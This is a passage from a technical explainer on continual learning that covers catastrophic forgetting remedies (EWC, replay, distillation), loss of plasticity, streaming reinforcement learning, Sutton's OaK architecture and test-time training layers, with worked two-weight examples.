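The last term doesn't depend on the weights. The first term on the right is the negative of B's loss, so everything the network needs to retain about A is in the middle term. That term is too complicated to compute, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$. Its logarithm is the quadratic penalty. The width of the curve in each direction comes from the Fisher information,

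$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

which is the average squared gradient for weight $i$ on A's examples. Near a minimum it matches the curvature of A's loss, so a high value means that A's loss climbs steeply when the weight moves. Chaudhry and colleagues show that, for small changes and with $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty also approximates the KL divergence between the old network's answers and the new one's.

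In the two-weight example, A's loss has curvature 2 for $w_1$ and 0.02 for $w_2$. With these as the importances and $\lambda = 1$, training minimises

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2 + (w_1 - 1)^2 + 0.01\,w_2^2$$

and ends near $(1.02, 1.96)$. A's loss is about 0.04 and B's is close to zero. Treating both weights as equally important gives a much worse result. If each had the average importance of 1.01, training would end near $(1.80, 0.80)$, with a loss of 0.64 on A and 0.16 on B. Too strong a penalty also has a cost. With the correct importances but $\lambda = 100$, A's loss falls to 0.01, but B's stays at 0.99, so the network has hardly learned B.

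Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They made a series of tasks from images of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks, and an equal penalty on all weights left too little freedom to learn the new ones. Elastic weight consolidation learned a long sequence with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, with each game's score capped at 1, the level of human play. Without elastic weight consolidation, the agent's total over all ten games stayed below 1. With it, the agent learned to play several games. The agent also had some separate weights and a separate store of recent experience for each game, so the penalty wasn't solely responsible for the result.

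The method needs to know when one task ends, because that is when it saves the weights and computes their importances. The original version stores a separate set of importances for every task, each as large as the network, and needs another pass through the task's data to compute them. Chaudhry and colleagues replace the separate sets with a single running average. Computing the importances exactly also takes more computation as the number of possible outputs grows, according to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. If the network fits A almost perfectly, its gradients on A are close to zero, so the importances are too, and the penalty protects almost nothing.

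Penalties also work poorly when a network has to distinguish classes that never appeared together in training. Suppose it first learns to tell pianos from guitars, and later saxophones from violins. Keeping the old weights nearly intact preserves the first distinction, but neither task trains the network to tell a guitar from a violin.

### Replay

Replay mixes examples from old tasks into the training on new ones. Training then minimises the sum of the two losses, so the gradient includes the information about A that B's gradient lacks. In the two-weight example, replaying all of A's data would lead to the same point as the penalty with $\lambda = 1$, because A's loss there is exactly quadratic. In a real network, the penalty only approximates A's loss, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from the old solution. Replay still uses the actual loss on the stored examples,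 however far the weights move.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use stored examples from earlier tasks to constrain each training step. Before each step, their method computes the gradient of the loss on each earlier task's examples. If the proposed step would increase any of those losses, the method replaces it with the nearest step that would not. The constraint still allows those losses to fall, so learning a new task can improve performance on earlier ones. They compared several methods on 20 digit-recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle.

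| Method | Average accuracy, one pass through the data | Backward transfer | Average accuracy, five passes | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| A small separate network for each task | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Constraint from stored examples | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
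| One network, all tasks shuffled together | 0.83 | – | 0.89 | – |

A network that stored examples and learned tasks in sequence did as well as one trained on all the tasks at once. Elastic weight consolidation barely beat the unprotected network after one pass through the data, and its advantage grew only with more training. Average accuracy on a sequence of photograph tasks rose from 0.49 with 200 stored images to 0.65 with 5,120.

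Replay doesn't have to repeat all the earlier training, because keeping an ability usually takes less training than acquiring it. Hou and colleagues describe work on language models of 405 million and 10 billion weights in which replaying a small share of the original training data, with a suitable learning-rate schedule, kept the damage from new text close to negligible. But the protection can be uneven. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of classes were forgotten considerably more than the rest despite replay. Tuytelaars reported to the 2025 seminar that networks first forget what they learned most slowly, and that choosing stored examples accordingly can reduce forgetting.

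A deployed agent may have no suitable data to replay. The company that trained a coding assistant has the original data, but a customer who runs a copy of the model usually doesn't. The customer's own files may be confidential, and the customer may want the assistant to delete them when a project ends. A separate model can generate imitation examples instead, but training a good generator is difficult when the data are complex, and the generator must itself learn continually.

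### Distillation from the old model

Distillation keeps the network's behaviour stable without restricting particular weights. Before training on B, the system saves a copy of the old network. During training, it gives both networks the same inputs and adds a penalty when their answers differ:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{x \in \mathcal{A}} d\big(f_\theta(x), f_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

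Here $f_{\theta^*}$ is the saved copy, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of inputs, and $d$ measures how much two answers differ, such as the KL divergence. The weights can change a lot as long as the answers on those inputs stay similar. This avoids estimating how important each weight is, which van de Ven and colleagues consider very hard because the relation between a network's weights and its behaviour is complex.

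Distillation doesn't need correct answers for its inputs, because it uses the old network's answers as targets. Some versions use the new task's inputs, so they store no old data. This works well when the tasks have similar inputs, such as two sets of natural photographs, but isn't guaranteed to work when the inputs differ. If the coding assistant compared its old and new answers only on questions about the new library, the comparison could miss damage to its ability to write database queries. Distillation also preserves the old network's mistakes, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato object that holding old answers fixed prevents later learning from improving them.

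### Separate and added weights

If two tasks use different weights, training on one can't damage the other. In the two-weight example, the system could freeze $w_1$ and $w_2$ at $(1, 0)$ and add a third weight for B, with the loss $(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 - 3)^2$. Setting $w_3$ to 2 reduces B's loss to zero, and A's loss stays at zero as long as $w_3$ is switched off for A.

Some methods give each task its own output layer or its own subset of the network's units, and others add a new module for each task and freeze the earlier ones. Developers often adapt a language model by freezing it and training a small set of added weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

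Complete separation also prevents learning on one task from improving performance on another. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's test, separate networks forgot nothing, but their average accuracy after one pass was only 0.56. Each had a twentieth of the shared network's hidden units and could learn only from its own 1,000 examples. Adding a module for each task avoids dividing a fixed number of units among the tasks, but makes the system grow with every task. The system also has to choose the right module each time, so it must learn to recognise which task an input belongs to without forgetting how to recognise earlier tasks.

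### When nobody marks the end of a task

Most of these methods were developed on benchmarks with clear boundaries between tasks. A coding assistant may fix a bug, explain an error message and return to a database it worked on yesterday, all within an hour and with no signal marking the end of each task. Without that signal, it can't determine when to save a copy of its weights, when to compute how important each weight is, or which module to train.

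Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent also had to solve this problem. It built a statistical model of what each game looked like and started a new one whenever its existing models fit recent images poorly. This worked well, since telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly. But the ten Atari games look very different from one another, while two software projects can look almost the same and still follow different conventions. The agent also protected what it had learned about a game only after 20 million frames, or about 93 hours of play at 60 frames per second.

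An agent also needs a way to notice when it has forgotten something. On a benchmark, researchers have test questions for every old task. Nobody has a list of everything a large general model can do, and Kanan and colleagues report that testing can easily cost more than the fine-tuning it checks. Even small updates may damage abilities that nobody expected them to affect. Van de Weijer told the seminar that image generators showed catastrophic forgetting after tasks that required only minimal changes to their weights.

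### How brains avoid the problem

The theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly put forward in 1995, holds that mammals avoid catastrophic forgetting by dividing learning between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, using groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex adjusts its connections gradually. Neuroscientists believe the brain stabilises new memories by reactivating the patterns of earlier experiences, and replay in neural networks resembles this process.

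Elastic weight consolidation has a different biological counterpart. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow stronger and larger, and they stay enlarged for months while the mouse learns other things. When researchers erased only these connections, the mouse lost the skill.

The division of labour doesn't protect animals in every case. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, and then after 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had to change to 8, as if they had forgotten the original interval. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. Rats have a hippocampus too, so having both systems evidently isn't enough to prevent forgetting. In one set of experiments that van de Ven and colleagues cite, people, unlike networks, learned better when they practised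 one task at a time than when the tasks were mixed.

### Loss of plasticity

Replay and penalties are meant to preserve what a network already knows, but they don't ensure that it can keep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) tested this ability separately by training networks on long sequences of tasks and measuring how well they learned each new one.

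In the main test, each task was to distinguish two classes of photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. One task might be cats versus houses and the next stop signs versus school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder over time. On early tasks the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, the networks did about as well as a simple linear classifier or worse, at every step size tested.

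In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of objects, five more at a time. It continued to train on all the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Up to 40 classes, its earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After that it was less accurate, by 5% at 100 classes.

The most severe failures occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot did worse with each change. Even on an unchanging floor, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Experiments of this kind typically stop at 3 million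 steps, about when the decline began. The collapse on the unchanging floor involved both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the robot forgot how to walk well and couldn't relearn it.

### What goes wrong inside the network

The learning rule is the same on the 2,000th task as on the first, so the cause must be in the weights. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline.

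Some units became inactive. In these networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient through the unit is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing and it usually stays inactive, or "dead". On a sequence of 800 scrambled-digit tasks, up to a quarter of the units died with plain gradient descent at one step size, and up to about 60% died with Adam, the most common refinement of gradient descent.

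The weights also grew larger on average, which can make gradient descent slower and less stable. The units became less diverse, as measured by the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's output. If 100 units all respond to images in one of five ways, a new task has only about five features to build on. A fresh network starts with small random weights and a wide variety of features, and training gradually reduces this variety.

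These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss worse but barely changed any of the three measures.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy restores some of the initial randomness throughout training. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing the gradient in a network. *Continual* backpropagation adds a search for units that contribute little, and gives them a fresh start. After each ordinary gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

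1. It adds one to the age of each unit and updates the unit's utility,

$$u_i \leftarrow \beta u_i + (1 - \beta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ its outgoing weights, and $\beta = 0.99$. The utility is thus a running average of how strongly the unit affects the next layer.

2. It counts the units older than a set threshold, multiplies the count by a small replacement rate $\rho$, and adds the result to a running total.

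3. When the total exceeds one, it picks the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough and subtracts one from the total.

4. It draws new random incoming weights for that unit and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's current answers. It also resets the unit's utility and age to zero. The age threshold gives the new unit time to become useful before it can be replaced in turn.

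Replacements are rare. In a layer of 512 units with $\rho = 0.00001$, about one unit is replaced every 200 steps. Gradient descent then determines whether the new unit becomes useful.

This fully prevented the decline in the 100-class test and kept performance high over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the last task, the network reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a network trained from scratch, so it still benefited from its earlier learning. Other methods had mixed results.

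| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Pulls all weights towards zero | Worked on ImageNet, only partly on scrambled digits; the ant's weights became too small for it to settle on good behaviour |
| Shrink and Perturb | Pulls weights towards zero and adds random noise to all of them | Almost solved scrambled digits, but only with the right amount of noise |
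| Adam with adjusted settings | Avoids sudden large updates | Delayed the ant's decline |
| ReDo | Restarts little-used units by a different rule | Better than plain PPO on the ant, but worse than L2 regularisation |
| Continual backpropagation | Restarts one little-used unit at a time | Best overall; on the ant, it also needed mild L2 regularisation and a well-chosen replacement rate |

The comparison with ReDo was preliminary, and the networks were small by current standards. Larger networks lost less plasticity on the scrambled digits, though even the largest lost some. The decline also takes many tasks to build up, so Dohare and colleagues don't expect a large benefit from preserving plasticity when a developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model only a few times. Results that Patil presented at the 2025 seminar fit this expectation. Continued pre-training on updated data improved protein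 language models, which could do better than models trained the traditional way. Several continual-learning methods improved the results further. Unlike a model that is fine-tuned a few times, an agent that updates itself after every interaction could go through thousands of small changes in its task within months.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He proposed giving every weight its own step size, which the network learns from experience, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. The network would also keep generating new units and testing whether they are useful, as in continual backpropagation.

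Separate step sizes can work in principle. In the two-weight example, suppose $w_2$ has a step size 100 times that of $w_1$. Plain gradient descent on B then ends near $(1.02, 1.98)$, where B's loss is zero and A's is 0.04. This is nearly the same result as elastic weight consolidation, without a stored solution or a penalty. But the right step sizes are hard to learn. Someone who knows A's loss can work them out directly, while an agent has to infer them from a stream of experience in which A may not come up again for months.

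Dohare and colleagues write that continual backpropagation, in its current form, doesn't tackle forgetting. Its utility measure is based only on current data, so a unit that matters for a rarely used skill can look useless and get replaced. They suggest a longer-term measure as future work. Javed adds that developers couldn't switch an existing model to the new algorithms, but would have to train one from scratch so that it learns how to learn along the way. Sutton says Oak Lab hopes to combine the two parts well in the next couple of years. So far, the methods with the best results against forgetting mostly rely on stored data, which Sutton's approach is meant to do without.

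No algorithm can remove all forgetting from a network of fixed size. In the example, no values of $w_1$ and $w_2$ bring both losses to zero. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep adjusting its approximations to suit the part of the world it is in. An algorithm might still prevent sudden, indiscriminate forgetting. Kanan went further at the seminar and called minimising forgetting "the wrong goal". He would instead maximise, for each unit of computing power, the abilities a model retains and the help they give with new tasks. By that standard, a coding assistant loses nothing when it forgets the functions of a library its team has abandoned, and an update that preserved them but made the assistant worse at using the new library would be a failure.

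## Learning from every step of experience

Sutton and Javed accept that an agent can't keep everything it learns, but they still want it to learn at every step of its life. Their main argument is the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it has to keep adjusting them because none it can store works well everywhere.

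The argument applies even if the world follows fixed rules, because a large, stable world looks non-stationary to a small agent. For example, a coding assistant that moves from one team's software to another's encounters new patterns, although neither program has changed.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, the hosts objected that developers can generate unlimited synthetic data, and that companies have trained self-driving cars effectively in simulators. Sutton replied that any simulator is a tiny world that gets details wrong, such as the wear in a robot's motors. Javed agreed that simulation is useful, but said engineers have to notice and fix each mismatch with reality. He would rather the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

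Researchers disagree about how to express the big world hypothesis mathematically. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) describe a small agent that has to take in, keep and discard the right information. They also criticise existing test environments for changing in unnatural ways. Some formal models cap how much information the agent can hold. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead places the agent inside its environment, so the environment necessarily has more capacity than the agent.

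The hypothesis gives an agent a reason to keep changing, but it doesn't show that the change has to happen in the weights. An assistant that rewrites its notes for each project is also adapting to its part of the world. Javed argues that some changes are too fundamental to handle by rewriting notes. For example, people who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

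### When the best agents never stop learning

The definition by Abel and colleagues makes "never stops learning" precise. Let $B$ be a set of fixed behaviours, such as all the policies that one network can produce with different weights. A learning rule $\sigma$ picks a member of $B$ after every possible history $h$ of actions and observations. The set $B$ *generates* an agent $\pi$ if some learning rule reproduces everything the agent does:

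$$\pi(h) = \sigma(h)(h) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that can occur}$$

The agent *reaches* $B$ if, after some possible history $h$, it acts like a single member $b$ of $B$ from then on:

$$\pi(hh') = b(hh') \quad \text{for every possible continuation } h'$$

An agent learns continually, relative to a set of behaviours $B$, if $B$ generates the agent and the agent never settles on one behaviour in $B$. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if every optimal agent learns continually in this sense, so no fixed behaviour in $B$ is optimal. $B$ must therefore be limited, for example by the size of the network, which connects the definition to the big world hypothesis.

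Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with ten small grid worlds that have different walls and rewards. At each step, the current world has a 0.1% chance of being replaced by another, and the agent gets no signal when this happens. They compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. One kept its step size at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size earned more reward on average.

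### Constant and learned step sizes

A single number is enough to show why. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity $y$ from repeated readings and corrects its estimate $\hat{y}$ after each one:

$$\hat{y} \leftarrow \hat{y} + \alpha\,(y - \hat{y})$$

If the step size $\alpha$ is $1/n$ at the $n$th reading, the estimate is the average of all readings so far. If the quantity stays at 0 for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 10, this average reaches only 0.91 after 100 more steps, because each old reading still counts as much as each new one. With a constant step size of 0.1, old readings count for less over time, and the estimate reaches 9.9997 after the same 100 steps.

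With a constant step size $\alpha$, the estimate keeps reacting to noise in the readings. If each reading is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a typical error of $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$.

| Step size | Typical error from noise just before the jump | Estimate 100 steps after the jump, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ (running average) | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Constant 0.01 | 0.07 | 6.34 |
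| Constant 0.1 | 0.23 | 9.9997 |

No single step size suits both periods, and an agent with millions of weights would need a different one for each. Sutton's IDBD algorithm (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, 1992) learns them. *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets it out for a linear predictor, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. After each prediction, with error $\delta$, the algorithm updates four numbers for every weight:

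$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow e^{\beta_i}$$

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i\,[1 - \alpha_i x_i^2]^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

Here $\theta$ controls how fast the step sizes change, $h_i$ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. If the new error would move the weight in the same direction as the recent changes, the earlier steps were too small and $\alpha_i$ rises. If the direction keeps reversing, the changes are responding to noise and $\alpha_i$ falls.

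In the tracking example, if the input is always 1, $\theta$ is 0.01 and the step size starts at 0.1, the algorithm uses step sizes of 0.100, 0.109 and 0.127 on the first three steps after the jump. The estimate passes 9 after 10 steps, compared with 22 for the constant step size. Noise around a fixed value would then gradually reduce the step size again.

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) contrasts IDBD with Adam and RMSProp, which also give each weight its own step size but set it by a normalising formula. IDBD adjusts both the weights and their step sizes to reduce the same loss. In a test where some of the correct weights kept flipping and others stayed constant, IDBD learned large step sizes for the changing weights and small ones for the constant weights. Sutton relies on this behaviour to reduce forgetting, but IDBD is for linear predictors, and a deep network is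 much harder to control.

### Learning from one step to the next

The tracking agent receives the correct value at every step. An agent working towards a distant reward doesn't, and may have to wait a long time to find out how well it did. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the agent's own next prediction as a provisional answer. If $v(s)$ is the predicted sum of discounted future rewards from situation $s$, one step gives the TD error and the update

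$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla v(s_t)$$

Suppose the household robot is fetching a cup. It values a closed cupboard at 0.5 and an open one at 0.8, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It opens the door and gets no reward yet, so the TD error is $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.22$. If each situation has its own weight and the step size is 0.1, the value of the closed cupboard rises to 0.522. The robot has learned from this step before finding the cup, and it can discard the record of the step.

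One-step updates pass credit back slowly. An eligibility trace speeds this up by keeping a fading sum of past gradients:

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\,z_{t-1} + \nabla v(s_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,z_t$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, a surprise also changes the value of the previous situation at 72% strength, and the one before that at 52%. The trace needs one number per weight, however long the robot has been running.

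These methods worked well with tables and linear models but were unstable with deep networks. The developers of DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games in 2015, reported that without stored experience it "could get stuck in a poor local minimum, or even diverge catastrophically". DQN therefore stored its experience and trained on random batches of it. A batch averages out unusually large updates and mixes old situations with new ones, and graphics processors handle batches efficiently. But a new experience has no effect until the program samples it, camera images take up a lot of memory, and stored experience goes out of date when the world changes.

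### Deep reinforcement learning without stored experience

Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, measured how much standard algorithms depend on stored experience. They reduced the memory of DQN, PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, to a single step and tested them on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best average result of any method, the median scores were close to 0, even though the researchers picked the best of 30 settings for each task. Deep versions of two classical streaming algorithms did no better. The researchers call this failure the *stream barrier*. The three standard algorithms recovered once they had enough stored experience.

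Their remedy, Stream-X, adds three kinds of protection to the classical algorithms. The first puts inputs and rewards on a standard scale using running estimates of their mean and variance, so that a game with scores in the thousands doesn't produce updates thousands of times larger. The second stabilises the network's internal signals by rescaling them within each layer, and starts the network with few non-zero connections, so that learning about one situation interferes less with others. The third limits the size of every update. If $u_t$ is the change that TD learning proposes for a weight, the algorithm applies

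$$m_t = \max(\beta\,m_{t-1},\,|u_t|), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\frac{u_t}{m_t + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. No weight can move by more than $\alpha$ in one step. The limit also slows learning after a shock. If proposals usually have size 1 and one of size 100 arrives, then with $\beta = 0.99$ it takes about 460 steps for ordinary proposals to regain their full effect.

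This limit is in the revised 2026 version of the paper. The original used an optimiser called ObGD, which approximates a search for the largest stable step (*Squeezing More from the Stream*, 2026).

Stream-X often matched algorithms that store experience, using one setting per algorithm for all tasks. The effect of removing a single protection varied widely between tasks. On the Atari game Frostbite, performance collapsed without the rescaling within layers, while on Enduro only removing the limit on updates made much difference.

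The test most relevant to continual learning used the simulated four-legged "ant" from Dohare and colleagues' work on plasticity. The floor switched between high and very low friction every 2 million steps, for ten periods, with no signal to the agent. SAC learned to walk on the first surface, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and never properly recovered. PPO avoided a similar collapse but didn't steadily improve. The streaming agent recovered after every switch, and between its first and fifth visits to each surface, its score rose by about 850 points on the high-friction floor and 1,000 on the slippery one. Elsayed and colleagues can't tell whether the agent retained its earlier skills or relearned them quickly, so the result is not evidence that it avoided forgetting.

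The method also ran on hardware. An ant robot spent 11 hours in a laboratory learning to turn towards a fixed direction, while people walked past and daylight faded. By the tenth hour it had nearly eliminated its error, though a frozen, pretrained network processed its camera images. Another agent learned the game Pong from 32 × 32-pixel images on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. Storing a million such images would take about a gigabyte. Over 500,000 steps, the agent's win rate rose from about 45% in the first 50,000 to about 97% in the last 50,000.

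The approach still needs a lot of experience. The main Atari runs lasted 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. The networks were simple, and the task changed during a run only in the two ant experiments.

### What has followed

Later work has mostly tried to choose better step sizes. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, first decide what effect an update should have and then solve for the step size. To move a prediction a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its target, they set

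$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nabla v(s_t) \rVert^2}$$

so steep gradients get small steps and flat ones large steps. For the policy, they aim for a typical change in the probability of the chosen action, which roughly controls the KL divergence between the old and new policies. This isn't a hard limit, and a rare, very surprising outcome can still change the policy a lot. Their agents frequently matched methods that use batches or replay.

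Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when separate step sizes are combined with eligibility traces, each gradient has to be multiplied by the step size of that moment before it enters the trace. Earlier work multiplied the whole trace by the current step size, which gives past gradients the wrong weight. Adam's step sizes can't be correctly applied that early, because they depend on errors that the agent hasn't yet observed. An optimiser that avoids this problem matched Stream-X on simulated robots and beat it on every game in MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari. It was comparable to PPO or better in most environments.

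Streaming agents also need to remember what they can no longer see. The usual way to train a network with internal memory is to work backwards through a stored sequence. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) carries the gradient forwards instead, which is computationally practical when each memory unit feeds back only to itself.

Other researchers have relaxed the ban on storage. *Squeezing More from the Stream* allows a small buffer of fixed size, on the grounds that a deployed device is limited by its single source of data. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) found that learning tasks such as four-legged walking from scratch in a stream was too inefficient, so it pretrains the robot's policy in parallel simulations, then adapts it by streaming.

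### The OaK architecture

Streaming algorithms improve an agent's reactions, but Sutton also wants the agent to form its own concepts and plan with them. His design for this is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, which he presented in 2025. As Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises it, every component learns continually, and every weight has its own learned step size. The agent tests each step size on new examples as they arrive, which is the idea behind IDBD. The agent also keeps creating abstractions in five steps. For the household robot, they might go as follows:

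1. *Feature construction.* The robot forms a new internal signal, for instance one that is active when a cupboard is open.
2. *Subtask.* It sets itself the problem of making that signal active.
3. *Option.* By trial and error, it learns a way of acting that solves the subtask, and when to stop. Such a package is called an option.
4. *Model.* It learns to predict where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
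5. *Planning.* It combines options into a plan, such as going to the kitchen, opening the cupboard and taking a cup, without working out each motor command.

Planning then shows which features were useful, and this should guide the construction of new ones. OaK lets part of the learning method, the step sizes, change with experience, whereas Dupoux and colleagues keep System M fixed for life.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ran the steps from subtask to planning in a small grid world with four rooms. Its subtasks also count the ordinary reward collected on the way, so a robot wouldn't break the cupboard to open it. However, the paper ran the steps one after another and left running them all at once to future work. According to *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), deep networks still can't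 learn continually in a reliable way, and there is still no good way to generate features.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital's hosts that nobody in the field has yet built an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself. The qualification matters because game-playing programs already plan with learned models.

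### Oak Lab's results and aims

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's company, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 to pursue this programme. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet* quotes the lab's aim of developing algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data". An agent built this way would keep no recordings of its experience, but it could still learn from situations it simulates with its own model.

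The lab's published results are much narrower than the OaK design. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, which tested IDBD and a version for neural networks, NetworkIDBD, on data that mixed predictable signals with noise. Ordinary gradient descent fit the noise, while the two methods learned the predictable pattern. This supports one component of OaK, the learned step sizes.

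The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed calls this impossible with current technology, because holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so to reach 20 watts by then, the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today. Over five years, the same rate gives only a tenfold improvement. Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks will keep large AI companies from trying this approach.

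### The era of experience and the case for pretraining

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton make the wider argument that agents should keep learning from the consequences of their own actions for as long as they run. As *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) summarises their reasoning, today's most capable systems learn mostly from human books, code, demonstrations and preferences, and a system that only reproduces human knowledge can't reliably discover anything beyond it.

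Pretrained models, however, already do far harder things than these streaming agents. A coding assistant can read a description of a fault in a large program and fix it. Each streaming agent learns a single task, such as playing an Atari game, walking, or turning to face a given direction, from a reward that its designers wrote. One of Sequoia Capital's hosts made a similar point by saying that squirrels are very good at jumping between trees but can't prove theorems, which people learn to do at school.

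Sutton replied that jumping may be the harder problem for a machine. He said AI can do mathematics because the effect of each step in a proof is known in advance, as it is for a move in Go. In most of the world, an agent first has to learn what its actions do. This is a reason to expect pretrained models to struggle in unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't show that streaming agents will reach the abilities that pretraining already provides. Streaming agents have had modest results, but they started with simple networks and no human text, so those results don't rule it out.

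The two sides are closer on pretraining than the essay suggests. Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough but says they cover perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed does not object to any amount of pretraining as long as the model can keep learning afterwards.

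## Networks that change their weights while reading

Some recent language models have a learning step built into how they process text, so some of their weights change as they read. Pretraining prepares them to learn from later text in this way. This is the two-level optimisation of Dupoux and colleagues, with learning over a single text instead of a lifetime.

Researchers developed these networks mainly to process long texts with less computation. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a key (a kind of label), a value (the content stored under it) and a query, which it compares with earlier keys to select which values to use. The layer keeps every key and value, so it can look up exact details, but each new token takes more computation than the last. A recurrent layer compresses the text so far into a state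 of fixed size. Its computation per token stays constant, but a small state can't hold much of a long text.

### A layer that trains on its input

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed a recurrent layer whose state is itself a small neural network. They call it a test-time training (TTT) layer. For each token, the inner network tries to predict the value from the key, and the layer takes a gradient step to reduce the error. If the inner network is a single matrix $W$, the step is

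$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(Wk - v)\,k^{\top}$$

where $k$ is the key, $v$ the value and $\eta$ the step size. To read from this memory, the layer multiplies $W$ by the token's query.

Suppose $W$ starts at $(0, 0)$, the key is $(1, 0)$, the value is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The recalled value is 0, so the error is −2 and the step changes $W$ to $(1, 0)$. The recalled value is now 1. If the same pair comes up again, the error is −1, $W$ becomes $(1.5, 0)$ and the recalled value rises to 1.5.

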